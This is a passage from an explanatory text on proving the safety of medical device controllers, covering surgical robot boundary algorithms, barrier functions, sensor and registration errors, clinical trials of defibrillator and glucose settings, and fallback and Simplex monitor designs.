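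Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, tried to prove that a surgical robot's tool never crosses a boundary. They succeeded for a robot that responds instantly to a single boundary. They found one error when they accounted for the actual robot taking up to 18.2 milliseconds between decisions, and another when they accounted for surgeons using several boundaries.

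The delay can let a fast tool pass through the slow zone. If the surgeon's push would move a free tool at speed v, the robot reduces this to v × d/D, then holds that setting for a time τ until its next decision. The tool travels v × τ × d/D in that time, which is more than the remaining distance d whenever vτ is greater than the zone's width D. With a slow zone 1 mm wide, this would happen above 55 mm/s. Whether a surgeon could reach the critical speed depends on the width of the zone and the robot's speed limit.

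The other error occurs where two boundaries meet at an acute angle. The algorithm corrects the velocity for one boundary after the other, and the later correction can undo the earlier one. Suppose a floor and a sloping wall meet at 60 degrees, the tool is in the corner, and the surgeon pushes it along the floor into the wall at 10 mm/s. If the algorithm handles the floor first, it makes no correction there. It then adds 8.7 mm/s at right angles to the wall to stop the tool. Because the wall leans over the floor, this correction points partly downwards, and the tool passes through the floor at 4.3 mm/s. If the algorithm handles the wall first, the tool passes through the wall at 2.2 mm/s.

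Medical Xpress' *Technique finds software bugs in surgical robots and helps developers fix flaws* (2013) reports that engineers had tested the robot extensively, including on cadavers, and that it worked in the arrangements they tried. In the case of the corner problem, the designers had noticed an irregularity at acute angles but did not know whether it mattered in practice. The attempted proof produced a case in which it did. KIT's *Provable Safety in Medical Robotics* therefore slightly overstates the corner problem when it says that testing and validation had missed both errors.

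The corrected algorithm predicts the tool's path until the next decision. It distinguishes seven cases, depending on whether the tool is moving or accelerating towards the boundary and whether it would cross in time. It enforces the boundary in only three of these cases, by multiplying the whole velocity by a factor k between 0 and 1. For example, if the tool is 0.3 mm from a boundary and would travel 0.4 mm towards it before the next decision, k is 0.75 and the tool just touches the boundary.

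Multiplication solves the corner problem because it never changes the tool's direction. With a smaller k, the tool ends up on the straight line between its current position and the position it would otherwise have reached. If both points are on the safe side of a flat boundary, so is everything between them. A correction for one boundary therefore cannot push the tool through another. However, a tool heading for a boundary also loses sideways speed, so it sticks a little where the older algorithm would have let it slide.

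Kouskoulas and colleagues then proved that the tool tip never crosses any boundary if it starts on the safe side of all of them. This holds for any number of flat boundaries in any position and orientation, and no set of cadaver tests could cover every such arrangement. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and checking it took 70 minutes on a laptop.

The theorem applies to the algorithm, not to the code that runs on the robot. It treats the tool tip as a point and assumes that the force changes at a steady rate between decisions and that the boundaries are in the right place relative to the patient. Because the low-level controller turns force into speed immediately, the tool in the model has no inertia and no braking distance.

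### When a guarantee assumes a safe controller

A safety proof that leaves out inertia can address a much easier problem than the real one. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that many guarantees based on barrier functions are flawed for this reason. By the standard theorem, a device stays in the safe set if its commands always satisfy the barrier inequality. The theorem is correct, but it helps only if such a command exists in every state of the set. Developers who don't check this are relying on an unproven assumption that a safe controller exists when they conclude that the device is safe.

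Kim's extreme example is an object that is touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light. The object's position is still permitted, so anyone who assumes that a safe controller exists for every permitted position can "prove" that the object won't cross the wall, even though with any limited braking force it would cross immediately.

The same error can occur with the surgical tool at ordinary speeds. Suppose a developer chooses h = d, the distance alone, and assumes the motors can set speed instantly. The barrier inequality becomes v ≤ α × d. With α = 100 per second, the filter lets the tool approach at 20 mm/s until it is 0.2 mm from the boundary, then requires the speed to fall in proportion to the distance. At 20 mm/s, this takes a deceleration of α × v, or 2,000 mm/s², but the brake can deliver only 500 mm/s². Even with full braking, the tool crosses the boundary at about 14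 mm/s and stops 0.2 mm beyond it.

Kim calls an unchecked function like this a candidate barrier function, and calls it a barrier function only if it satisfies the inequality under the device's actual limits. To show how much the difference matters, he simulated a robot among ten obstacles, with 100 runs for each setting. A robot that could set its speed directly never collided, whether it used a barrier function or a simple rule that its next position must be free of obstacles. When the robot had inertia and limited acceleration, the simple rule led to collisions in 87% to 93% of runs.

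A barrier function helped the robot with inertia only if the function's constants suited the available braking force. Low constants made the robot slow down early, and no run ended in a collision. With the highest constants, 50% to 82% of runs ended in one, depending on the speed limit. In some settings, the filter found no command that satisfied all its conditions in up to 8% of runs. Kim does not treat the runs without collisions as proof. By the 3/n rule, 100 such runs are compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%.

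The developer should state precisely what the safe set is, in which states the safety claim holds, and whether it covers the time between control decisions. They should then show that the actuator can deliver a suitable command in each of those states. If it can't, the developer can slow the device earlier, restrict its speed or shrink the safe set. For small systems, a computer can find the largest possible safe set or check a proposed one, for instance with sum-of-squares methods.

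In the tool example, lowering α to 25 per second is enough if the robot also limits the speed to 20 mm/s. The largest deceleration the filter can require is then 25 × 20 = 500 mm/s², which is the brake's limit. The filter starts to slow the tool 0.8 mm from the boundary, twice the braking distance, so the simpler formula makes the surgeon work more slowly near the edge. The barrier h = d − v²/(2b) wastes less space because it includes the brake's limit, b. Both versions still need extra distance for the delay.

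The check is harder with several boundaries or moving tissue. A command has to satisfy all the barriers at once, and there may be no such command even when each barrier allows some separately. In another of Kim's simulations, with 20 moving obstacles, a learned policy followed by a filter still had collisions in about one run in ten. He attributes this partly to conflicting conditions and partly to the time between decisions. *Safety in Automated Surgery with the da Vinci Robot*, a student thesis from Aalborg University, applies barriers to control around a beating heart. If the heart wall moves towards the tool at 30 mm/s, a tool at the boundary has to retreat at least that fast, so a guarantee also needs an upper limit on the speed of the tissue.

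Kim doesn't count how many published guarantees have this gap, so "many" is his judgement. Of the medical studies above, the anaesthesia study avoids it because Yousefi and colleagues included the pump's limits when they computed the kernel. The insulin study avoids it too, because Chen and colleagues analysed a particular controller with fixed rates, so they didn't have to assume that a suitable one exists. The skull-base proof is more vulnerable to the gap. It accounts for delay, and doing so revealed a real error, but a robot with a heavy arm would need a further proof that includes braking.

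Such a proof would need a value of the braking deceleration b measured on the finished robot, with its heaviest tool and at full speed. If wear later halves b from 500 to 250 mm/s², the braking distance at 20 mm/s doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 mm. The robot therefore also has to check during operation that its brake still matches the model.

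## Why a device with proven control can still harm patients

A worn brake can make a robot dangerous even though its proof is still correct, because the proof assumes an unworn brake. Other failures also occur when a device no longer matches the assumptions in its proof, and writing out the argument that connects the proof to patient safety makes them easier to find.

### The reasoning from proof to safety

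A developer who relies on a proof argues roughly like this:

1. In the model, the controller always has a certain property. For example, the tool never crosses a boundary.
2. The model describes the patient and the device.
3. As long as the property holds, the harm cannot occur.
4. Therefore, the patient is safe.

The theorem applies to the operating room if the model allows everything that can happen there. The model doesn't have to be accurate in any other way, so it may also allow events that no real patient or machine could produce.

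The argument is valid if "safe" means only that this one harm will not occur. But the mathematics proves only the statement about the model, and developers have to support the rest with measurements and clinical evidence. The rest includes separate claims that the model describes the patient's body, the sensors, the program and the hardware.

### Tissue that moves and patients who differ

A virtual boundary usually stays where the surgeon put it, even when the soft tissue around it moves. Suppose a boundary keeps a robot's tool at least 3 mm from a blood vessel in the liver, and an assistant then pulls the liver aside with 2 newtons of force. If the tissue gives way by 1 mm for every 0.4 newtons, the vessel moves 5 mm. If it moves towards the tool, it ends up 2 mm inside the permitted region, where the tool can cut it without crossing the boundary.

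The operation also changes the anatomy. After a surgeon opens the skull, fluid drains away and the brain can sink by about a centimetre, so a scan from that morning no longer shows where the brain's structures are. New images help only if they arrive often enough. STAR, the bowel-stitching robot, took one after each stitch, but swollen tissue and flexible skin still caused missed stitches in pigs.

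Patients can also differ from the model in how they respond to a drug. Suppose a proof about an insulin controller covers the middle 95% of people for each of the three parameters in the Bergman minimal model. If the parameters vary independently, only 0.95³, or 86%, of people fall within all three ranges, so the proof doesn't apply to 1 patient in 7. With ten parameters, it wouldn't apply to 4 in 10. Fewer patients fall outside the proof if the parameters tend to rise and fall together.

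Severe illness widens the differences between patients. Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009) report in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* that when staff aimed for the same narrow glucose range, intensive care patients received a mean of 50 units of insulin a day, with a standard deviation of 38. Part of this spread came from differences in feeding. About a third of these patients received corticosteroids, which raise the need for insulin, so a patient may, in the middle of treatment, leave the range that a proof covers.

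### Sensor and alignment errors

A proof about a measured quantity protects the patient only to the extent that the measurement is correct. If a robot's estimate of the distance to a vessel can be wrong by up to e, then

d_true ≥ d_measured − e

A controller that keeps d_measured at or above zero therefore guarantees only that the tool goes no more than e past the real boundary. To protect the vessel, the developer has to keep d_measured at or above e, which leaves the surgeon less room to work. This is practical when the error is small and has a known limit.

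Glucose sensors can have large errors. A person who sleeps on the sensor may make it read too low, because pressure on the skin disturbs the fluid around it. Suppose the true level is 150 milligrams per decilitre, but the reading drops to 80 and the controller stops a basal insulin supply of 1 unit an hour. If this lasts an hour and each unit would have lowered glucose by 50, the level will eventually be 50 higher than it would have been.

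An hour without insulin does little harm, but a whole night without it can be dangerous. An alarm may also wake the sleeper, who then eats sugar to treat a low that doesn't exist. When the person rolls over, the reading climbs quickly back to the true level. A controller that responds to the rate of change may react as it would to a meal and deliver too much insulin.

The insulin proof by Chen and colleagues allowed for sensor errors of up to 10 in either direction, so it does not cover an error of 70. Increasing the allowance would not solve the problem. To guarantee a true glucose level of at most 180 when readings may be 70 too low, the controller would have to keep readings at or below 110. To guarantee a level of at least 70 when readings may also be 10 too high, it would have to keep them at or above 80. No controller can keep readings between 80 and 110 in a person who eats normal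 meals, so the device has to recognise the false reading instead.

Surgical robots have a similar problem with registration, which can be wrong by a shift s and by a rotation θ. At a distance r from the centre of rotation, the total error can reach about

e = s + r × θ

where θ is in radians. With a shift of 0.5 mm and a rotation of 1 degree (0.0175 radians), the error is at most 0.85 mm at a point 20 mm from the centre and 2.25 mm at a point 100 mm away. A surgeon who checks the registration on nearby bone would find it within a limit of 1 mm. The larger error would more than use up the margin in the earlier example of milling beside an artery.

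Even an independent safety check can't detect a registration error if it uses the same registration. ROBODOC, a forerunner of the TSolution One, mills a cavity in the thigh bone for a hip implant, following a plan based on a CT scan. Jung, in *ROBODOC® System*, describes how its software checks during cutting that the cutter's tip is within a planned safety volume, with a margin of 3 mm. The volume is based on the implant's shape, not the cutting-path file, so the check can detect an error in that file. But if the registration is 4 mm off, the path and the safety volume both shift by 4 mm, and the cutter passes the check while milling in the wrong place.

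The scan can also be wrong. According to *Irregular rotation and shift of computer-assisted femoral stem implantation in THA* (2003), the two hip-milling systems then available used a bar attached to the leg to register the patient's movements during the CT scan. Other publications had reported misplaced implants, although the companies claimed that the bar allowed accurate placement. If the leg turns by 5 degrees between the images of the hip and those of the knee, and nobody notices, the bone in the plan will be twisted by 5 degrees. A robot that mills exactly to this plan will set the implant at the wrong angle to the knee.

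### From a verified design to a running program

Engineers usually prove theorems about equations with exact numbers, but a device runs a program that rounds them. Suppose an insulin controller for a small child calculates a dose of 0.02 units every five minutes, and the pump can deliver only multiples of 0.05 units. If the program rounds each dose to the nearest multiple, the pump delivers nothing, and the child misses 5.76 units over a day. A better program saves the remainder and delivers 0.05 units as soon as enough has built up. A proof that leaves out rounding applies equally to both programs.

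Timing can cause a similar mismatch. Suppose a program assumes that glucose readings arrive every five minutes, but radio interference blocks them for 20 minutes. If glucose falls by 20 mg/dL in that time, the true rate is 1 mg/dL per minute. The program divides by five and gets 4 mg/dL per minute, so it may stop the insulin unnecessarily. A monitor that reads the force on a surgical tool every 10 milliseconds can also miss a 2-millisecond spike. In the skull-base robot, the time between decisions invalidated the original boundary algorithm.

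Engineers can verify a program, but they rarely verify everything around it. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Its ordinary navigation software is unverified, so a separate program monitors it and can stop the robot. The robot is required to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The team verified the stopping program's decisions with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible behaviour of a program. They also verified the stopping program's integration with the rest of the robot.

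The requirement applies only to obstacles that the robot detects. If its laser scanner misses a glass door, the robot can hit the door without violating the requirement. The proof also does not cover the low-level processing of sensor data or the software that carries messages between programs. If a message arrives 0.1 second late, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels another 5 cm before it starts to brake. A surgical robot with a verified stopping program would also need evidence about its sensors and message delays.

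Hardware checks can cover part of this gap. Jung reports that ROBODOC has two position sensors on each joint and can shut down the arm if they disagree. Its safety system runs on a separate processor, so an error elsewhere is less likely to disable it. But joint sensors cannot detect when a tool bends beyond the last joint, as STAR's did in pigs.

### A precise robot and damaged muscle

Even if the model, the sensors and the program are all correct, the proved property may not prevent the harm that matters. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 154 patients who needed a hip replacement to manual surgery or surgery with the ROBODOC robot. Both groups received the same type of implant.

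| Result | ROBODOC | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 74 | 80 |
| Mean difference in leg length | 1.8 mm | 9.6 mm |
| Mean angle between implant and thigh bone | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Mean duration | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Dislocation | 11 of 61 (18%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Further surgery for repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp | 8 of 61 (13%) | 0 of 78 |

The robot placed the implant more accurately, but more patients in the robot group had a dislocation, in which the ball of the joint slips out of the socket. Some of the three clinical scores were better with the robot after six and twelve months, but none differed between the groups after two years.

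In every operation to correct these problems, the surgeons found a rupture of the gluteus medius tendon, which connects the bone to a muscle that steadies the hip. Honl and colleagues believed that muscle damage caused the dislocations. This is plausible, because the surgeon may have to move more tissue to make room for the robot's cutter, but it is not proven, because the surgeons saw the tendon only in patients who needed another operation.

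The figure of 61 excludes 13 patients whose operations the surgeons had to finish by hand because the system failed. This weakens the comparison, since the remaining patients are no longer a random group. But even if none of the 13 had a dislocation, the robotic group's rate would be 11 of 74, or 15%, still about four times the manual rate.

The trial shows that accurate milling does not guarantee a good result for the patient. The protections that Jung lists monitor the arm's joints and speed, the cutter's position and the force on the tool. The robot pauses at a force of 1.5 kilograms-force, about 15 newtons, and cuts the power at twice that. None of these protections measures damage to muscle. A proof that the cutter always stays inside the planned cavity could be correct for all 61 patients, including the 11 who had a dislocation.

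The trial tested one early robot with one implant, so it doesn't show that robots in general damage muscle. Later results look better but are weaker evidence. *Robotic-assisted total hip arthroplasty yields enhanced surgical and clinical outcomes* (2019) compared 113 robotic with 109 manual hip replacements at seven centres. Operating times were almost the same, at 80 and 79 minutes, and patients in the robotic group left hospital after 1.0 days instead of 1.6. The study was not randomised, so the shorter stay may reflect differences between patients or hospitals. Neither operating time nor length of stay shows whether the muscles were intact.

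### Defibrillators that wait longer

MADIT-RIT, a trial that Moss and colleagues published in 2012, provides more direct evidence about automatic treatment because only the device settings differed between groups. The trial randomly assigned 1,500 patients, who had all received an implanted defibrillator as a precaution, to one of three programs. These devices can deliver shocks or antitachycardia pacing, a short burst of rapid pulses that may end a fast heart rhythm painlessly.

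| Program | When treatment starts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | From 170 beats a minute, after 2.5 seconds or less | 34 of 514 (6.6%) |
| High-rate | From 200 beats a minute, after 2.5 seconds | 16 of 500 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | From 170 beats a minute, after 60 seconds, or sooner for faster rhythms | 21 of 486 (4.3%) |

Therapy is inappropriate when the device shocks or paces the heart for a rhythm other than a dangerous one from the lower chambers. The high-rate program reduced the rate of first inappropriate therapies by 79%, and the delayed program by 76%. Mortality was 55% lower with the high-rate program (95% confidence interval 15% to 76%) and 44% lower with the delayed program, though the interval for the delayed program just included no difference.

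An engineer could prove that a defibrillator begins to treat every rhythm above 170 beats a minute within 2.5 seconds. But in one trial, patients whose devices met that specification received more unnecessary treatment and died more often than those whose devices treated only faster rhythms. Cardiovascular Business' *AHA* reports that, in an editorial on the trial, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff argued against favouring quick detection and therapy.

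Patients in the high-rate and delayed groups also received fewer appropriate therapies. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) takes this as a sign that many of the slower dangerous rhythms end by themselves. If q is the share of episodes that would end during the delay, waiting is better when

q × H_treat > (1 − q) × H_wait

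Whether a device should treat an abnormal heart rhythm immediately or wait depends on how often such episodes end by themselves, the harm from an unnecessary treatment (H_treat), and the harm from treating a persistent rhythm late (H_wait). A theorem about the controller can't establish these numbers. If 90% of episodes end by themselves, waiting is better unless H_wait is more than nine times H_treat. If only 1% do, as might be the case for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, waiting is better only if H_treat is at least 99 times H_wait.

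The trial shows that the settings changed the outcome, but not how. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014) looked for an explanation in the same data in *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming*. Patients who had received an appropriate shock had about six times the risk of death, and those who had received inappropriate therapy had 2.6 times. Patients with sicker hearts need more shocks, so the shocks may not have caused these deaths. The estimated risk was no higher for patients who had received only appropriate pacing, but there were only 71 deaths in the trial, and the confidence interval ran from about a third of the risk to almost three times the risk.

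A larger trial, APPRAISE ATP, tested whether devices should try pacing before a shock. *Assessment of Antitachycardia Pacing in Primary Prevention Patients* (Schuger, Joung and colleagues, 2024) reports that among 2,595 patients followed for a mean of 38 months, 129 in the pacing group received a shock, compared with 178 in the shock-only group. The total number of shocks per patient-year did not differ significantly, because some patients had many. According to Healio (2024), the pacing group had more arrhythmia storms (clusters of dangerous rhythms) and slightly more deaths, though the difference in deaths could be due to chance. A treatment that delays the first shock therefore doesn't necessarily improve the overall result.

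Waiting to treat can also harm patients. *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) collected cases from four institutions in which normally functioning defibrillators did not treat ventricular fibrillation in time. Of the ten patients who were going about their daily lives when this happened, five died of the arrhythmia. The recommended rate threshold had interacted with features that differ between manufacturers, such as strict rules for deciding when an episode is over. Such cases accounted for 11% of all deaths during the study period. These cases do not overturn MADIT-RIT, because a collection of failures can't show how many other patients the same settings protected.

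According to *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, several large trials have shown that restricting treatment to the most severe rhythms lowers mortality, and guidelines now recommend it. The cases collected by Thøgersen and colleagues suggest that manufacturers and doctors should still check each threshold with the device that will use it.

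### A tighter glucose target

In the NICE-SUGAR trial, reported by Finfer and colleagues, staff at 42 hospitals gave insulin guided by an algorithm on a website. The trial didn't test a robot or an automatic device, but it is relevant to automatic control because it compared two blood glucose targets, and a controller can't detect whether its target is good for the patient.

A trial randomly assigned 6,104 intensive care patients to a tight glucose target of 81 to 108 milligrams per decilitre or a conventional target of 180 or less. Mean glucose was 115 in the tight group and 144 in the conventional group. Within 90 days, 829 of 3,010 patients (27.5%) in the tight group had died, compared with 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) in the conventional group. That is one additional death for every 38 patients given the tight target, although the confidence interval extends almost to no difference.

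Severe hypoglycaemia (blood glucose of 40 mg/dL or less) occurred in 6.8% of patients with the tight target and 0.5% with the conventional one. A faster and more accurate controller might have prevented many of these episodes. It is less clear whether it would have prevented the 78 additional deaths in the tight group. That group had 191 more patients with severe hypoglycaemia, and the episodes would have had to kill about 4 in 10 of those additional patients to explain the whole difference in deaths. Milder episodes may also have done harm, and the true difference in deaths may be smaller than 78.

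The American College of Cardiology's *Normoglycemia in Intensive Care Evaluation–Survival Using Glucose Algorithm Regulation* (2013) states that the harm could have come from low glucose levels, insulin or episodes of severe hypoglycaemia. A later analysis of the trial, *Hypoglycemia and Risk of Death in Critically Ill Patients* (2012), could not establish that hypoglycaemia caused the deaths. It is therefore unknown whether an automatic system that kept every patient within the tight range would have reduced deaths, increased them or made no difference.

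Combined data have since weakened the mortality finding. Adigbli, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults*, pooled the records of about 14,000 patients from 20 trials. In hospital, 27.3% died with intensive control and 26.8% with conventional control, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Severe hypoglycaemia was 3.4 times as common with intensive control, and no subgroup benefited. More recent dosing software has kept patients close to a tight target with few episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, but mortality was still about the same as with a looser target.

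Better control can thus remove a danger of the tight target without making that target worth choosing. A developer could hardly have learned this from a proof of control. Finfer and colleagues note that many professional organisations recommended tight control at the time, so a developer who followed their advice would have built a device that converged to a target with no demonstrated benefit.

### Fetzer's argument and the replies

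The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can apply to an abstract program but cannot guarantee what a physical computer will do.

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. For an abstract machine, people can make the premises true by definition. If the rules state that an instruction adds two numbers, then it adds them. In a physical chip, the instruction has to cause the addition, and it may fail to do so if the chip overheats, wears out or contains a design error. People can learn how the chip behaves only by observing it, so a conclusion about the chip can be no more certain than those observations.

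Arithmetic has the same limit. It is certain that 50 + 50 = 100, but 50 millilitres of alcohol mixed with 50 millilitres of water make only about 97 millilitres, because the molecules pack together more closely. The sum is correct, but it doesn't describe what happens when these liquids mix. Fetzer's objection applies to a medical device's patient as well as its chip, and people know far less about how a patient will respond than about how a chip will.

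Ten verification researchers wrote to the journal in 1989 to protest that Fetzer had misrepresented the aims of their field. If nobody expects a proof to give certainty about a physical machine, his conclusion is correct but refutes no one's position. Fetzer's objection would also apply to bridge calculations, which depend on the strength of real steel, and engineers handle that by testing the steel while continuing to calculate.

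Researchers also defend proofs on practical grounds. To prove that a tool will stop in time, an engineer has to write down the braking force, the longest delay and the largest sensor error. A bench test can succeed without anyone stating these assumptions, and nobody may notice when a later version of the robot no longer meets them. Proofs can also find errors that tests miss. KIT argues that the two errors in the skull-base robot were too subtle to find without a proof.

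That example shows that a proof can add something to careful testing, but not how often it does, because it involves only two errors in one robot, and the designers had already seen signs of one of them. The stronger argument for the proof is that it covers every arrangement of flat boundaries in the model.

Fetzer's argument rules out some claims that researchers still make. Benjumea and colleagues write that their process provides "strong guarantees" that the system is free from unexpected and dangerous behaviours. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit the method to safety rules for the application and exclude the safety of the overall system. Only the narrower claim follows from what they verified. The developer of a medical robot can likewise claim that a particular failure cannot occur when the patient and machine meet the stated assumptions, but not that the robot is safe.

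A device whose control has been proven still needs testing, but the proof can change which tests are needed. With a proof, the developer of a milling robot no longer has to try thousands of boundary arrangements and can spend that time measuring the brake, the delays and the registration error, on which the theorem depends.

The problem in the three trials is largely separate from Fetzer's. Perfect hardware would not have made the conventional defibrillator settings or the tight glucose target better for patients, and more exact milling would not have repaired a torn tendon. The choice of what to control mattered more than how well the machine followed its program. Only studies that compare patient outcomes can show whether a developer chose well. By contrast, a device can check some assumptions about its own sensors and motors during each treatment, and stop automatic control when they no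 longer hold.

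## Fallback modes and returning control to a person

When a device ends automatic control because an assumption has failed, the patient usually still needs treatment, such as air from a ventilator or insulin for type 1 diabetes. So the fallback mode has to keep the patient safe until someone takes over.

### From a fault to a person in control

The device detects the fault, ends automatic control, enters the fallback mode, alerts someone and hands over control. It has to complete the first three steps before the fault causes harm:

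t_detect + t_switch < T_harm

The fallback mode then has to remain safe for longer than the person needs to take over:

T_safe > t_notice + t_reach + t_decide + t_act

Here t_reach is the time the person needs to get to the patient or the controls. The two conditions separate the machine's task from the person's. T_harm may be a few milliseconds, so only a machine can respond within it, while a good fallback mode can make T_safe several minutes or hours.

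The FDA describes a drug-delivery device that can respond to a disconnected sensor by alerting the user and continuing at a predetermined rate without feedback. If an anaesthetist needs 90 seconds to notice the alarm, find the loose electrode and choose a dose, the predetermined rate has to suit the patient for at least that long. It probably will during a quiet part of the operation, but a new incision could make the rate too low within seconds.

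In its 2023 guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers account for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls when a fallback mode depends on a person. The device should not interfere when a user takes over. It should display why it changed mode, how to resolve the problem, how much drug it has delivered and how the patient's vital signs have changed. The manufacturer should also verify that users can carry out the tasks the fallback mode leaves to them.

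Returning to automatic control also needs care. If the anaesthetist gives 50 milligrams of propofol by hand while the controller is off, and the controller restarts without a record of that dose, it will underestimate the drug in the patient's body and may give too much. The FDA therefore recommends that the device prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave while the controller was off.

A disconnected sensor is easy to detect, but other faults are noticeable only because the treatment isn't working. For instance, a pump may have run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without bringing the patient to the target. The FDA wants the device to report this before control fails completely.

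A well-functioning controller can also hide a patient's decline. If a patient is slowly losing blood, a device that controls blood pressure will keep raising the dose of a drug that constricts the blood vessels. The pressure stays normal, so the pressure alarm doesn't sound, and the rising dose may be the clearest sign of trouble. The FDA recommends that devices display current and past doses, with alarms where necessary, and that they log mode changes and clinician interventions. Manufacturers could use this log to measure how long users take to respond.

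### Why stopping is not always safe

An emergency stop suits a machine that is dangerous only while it moves. The table compares four devices. The durations are rough estimates and don't describe particular products.

| Device | Effect of simply stopping | Possible fallback | How long the fallback stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | The body runs short of insulin within hours, which can lead to ketoacidosis | A preset background rate of insulin | Hours, if the rate suits the person and they dose for meals themselves |
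| Ventilator | A patient who can't breathe unaided runs short of oxygen within minutes | Ventilation at fixed settings | Minutes to hours, depending on how stable the patient is |
| Bone-milling robot | The cutter comes to rest in bone that hardly changes | Cutter off, arm held still, then withdrawal by the surgeon | Many minutes, but the patient stays under anaesthesia for longer |
| Robot holding a needle in the liver | The liver moves with the next breath and can tear on the rigid needle | Release of the needle, so that it moves with the liver | Minutes after release, but less than one breath if the robot keeps hold |

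For an insulin pump, the safe action depends on the patient's state. Stopping insulin is right when glucose is falling towards 70 milligrams per decilitre and wrong when it is 300 and rising. After a sensor failure, which can end closed-loop operation according to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, the pump no longer has the measurement it would need to choose. A preset rate is a compromise, and a simple calculation shows how long it might last:

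T_safe = distance to the danger limit / rate of drift

If the preset insulin rate is 0.2 units an hour too high and each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, glucose falls by about 10 mg/dL an hour. A person who starts at 120 mg/dL reaches 70 after 5 hours, but one who starts at 90 reaches it after 2. Neither would be safe overnight without an alarm that wakes them.

A ventilator can stop one control loop and keep another running. If the blood oxygen sensor slips off a finger, the ventilator can stop adjusting the oxygen fraction to the patient and still hold it at a value set by a clinician. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* classes holding a set value as a loop internal to the device. The choice of value matters because, for an adult, a brief excess of oxygen is usually less dangerous than a period with too little, but excess oxygen can damage a premature baby's eyes.

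The milling robot and the needle robot need opposite hardware. Brakes that lock when the power fails keep a cutter from dropping into soft tissue, but they would hold a needle rigid while the liver slides 10 or 20 mm past it. A needle robot could use a gripper that opens without power, or staff could pause the ventilator of an anaesthetised patient while they withdraw the needle. They would have limited time to do this, because the patient does not breathe during the pause.

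Even the milling robot's fallback requires surgeons to maintain their manual skills. When the robot failed in the hip trial by Honl and colleagues, surgeons could finish the operations only because they still knew how to do them by hand.

### Fixed limits on dose, force and speed

The simplest protection is a limit that the controller cannot exceed. The FDA suggests upper and lower limits on delivery, as well as limits on how quickly it may change and on the total delivered over time, including any amount the body has not yet responded to. For example, a system that mixes anaesthetic gases should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the share in ordinary air.

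A fixed limit works if the same value allows every treatment that patients need and excludes every dangerous one. The oxygen limit comes close to this, but an insulin limit does not. If a person's glucose is 180 and each unit of insulin lowers it by 50, then 2.2 units of insulin that has yet to take effect would bring it down to 70. A limit of 2.2 units would therefore protect this person between meals. However, a dinner with 60 grams of carbohydrate might require 6 units, and the limit would leave glucose high for the rest of the evening. Developers can raise the limit when the user announces a meal, although the protection then depends on the user eating it.

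Force limits have a similar weakness. A limit can stop a drill that unexpectedly hits hard bone, but a sharp blade may need less force to cut an artery than to cut the intended tissue. A speed limit protects against more kinds of error by lengthening T_harm, but it also makes the operation longer.

Safety limits do not have to make control worse. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* tested a simple control algorithm with added safety mechanisms. The system kept sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation simultaneously within their target ranges 87% of the time, compared with 73% in an earlier study. The two studies can't be compared directly, so the difference may have other causes. Automatic control was no worse than control by anaesthetists for any of the three effects.

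### A monitor that switches to a simpler controller

Unlike a fixed limit, a design called Simplex can take over the treatment. It combines a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A monitor checks the state of the system and switches to the simple controller when the complex one brings the system too close to danger. The complex controller can be a learned policy, because the safety claim depends on the monitor and the simple controller. The barrier-function filters described earlier correct single commands, whereas a Simplex monitor replaces the whole controller.

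The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still rescue the patient. For a quantity that must not fall below a limit, this means

margin ≥ worst fall until the next check + worst fall after the switch

Suppose an anaesthesia reading must stay above 40, and the fallback is a simple controller that stops the pump. The reading can fall by 1 point before the monitor's next check and by another 8 after the pump stops, because drug in the blood continues to pass into the brain. The monitor then has to switch to the fallback at 49. If the target is 50, it would interrupt treatment almost constantly.

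A monitor that also calculates how much drug is still on its way to the brain can wait longer before switching. If the calculation shows that the reading will fall by at most 2 more points, the monitor can switch at 43. However, the calculation depends on a patient model, and an error in that model can make the monitor switch too late.

The protection is also weaker if the monitor and the controller can fail together. In Benjumea and colleagues' nuclear inspection robot, the navigation software and the verified stopping program use scans from the same laser sensor, so both miss any obstacle the sensor doesn't detect. A medical monitor may likewise share a sensor, power supply or clock with the controller it checks, or a registration, as in ROBODOC.

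Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error in 1 of 1,000 operations, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of these errors. If nothing else can go wrong, a dangerous error gets through in 1 of 100,000 operations. If a sensor fault also misleads both the controller and the monitor in 1 of 10,000 operations, the rate rises to about 1 in 9,100. A monitor that missed ten times fewer errors would lower the rate only to about 1 in 9,900. A second sensor that works on a different principle would help far more.

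### Checking whether the proved model still fits

The monitors described so far check only whether the patient or the tool is close to danger. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives checks from a safety proof to test whether the proof's equations still describe what is happening.

Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank has a maximum level m and a current level x, and the controller chooses a flow f, which is negative when water drains. The longest time between two decisions is ε. Expressing the level in litres, the proof shows that the tank never overflows if every choice satisfies

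−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

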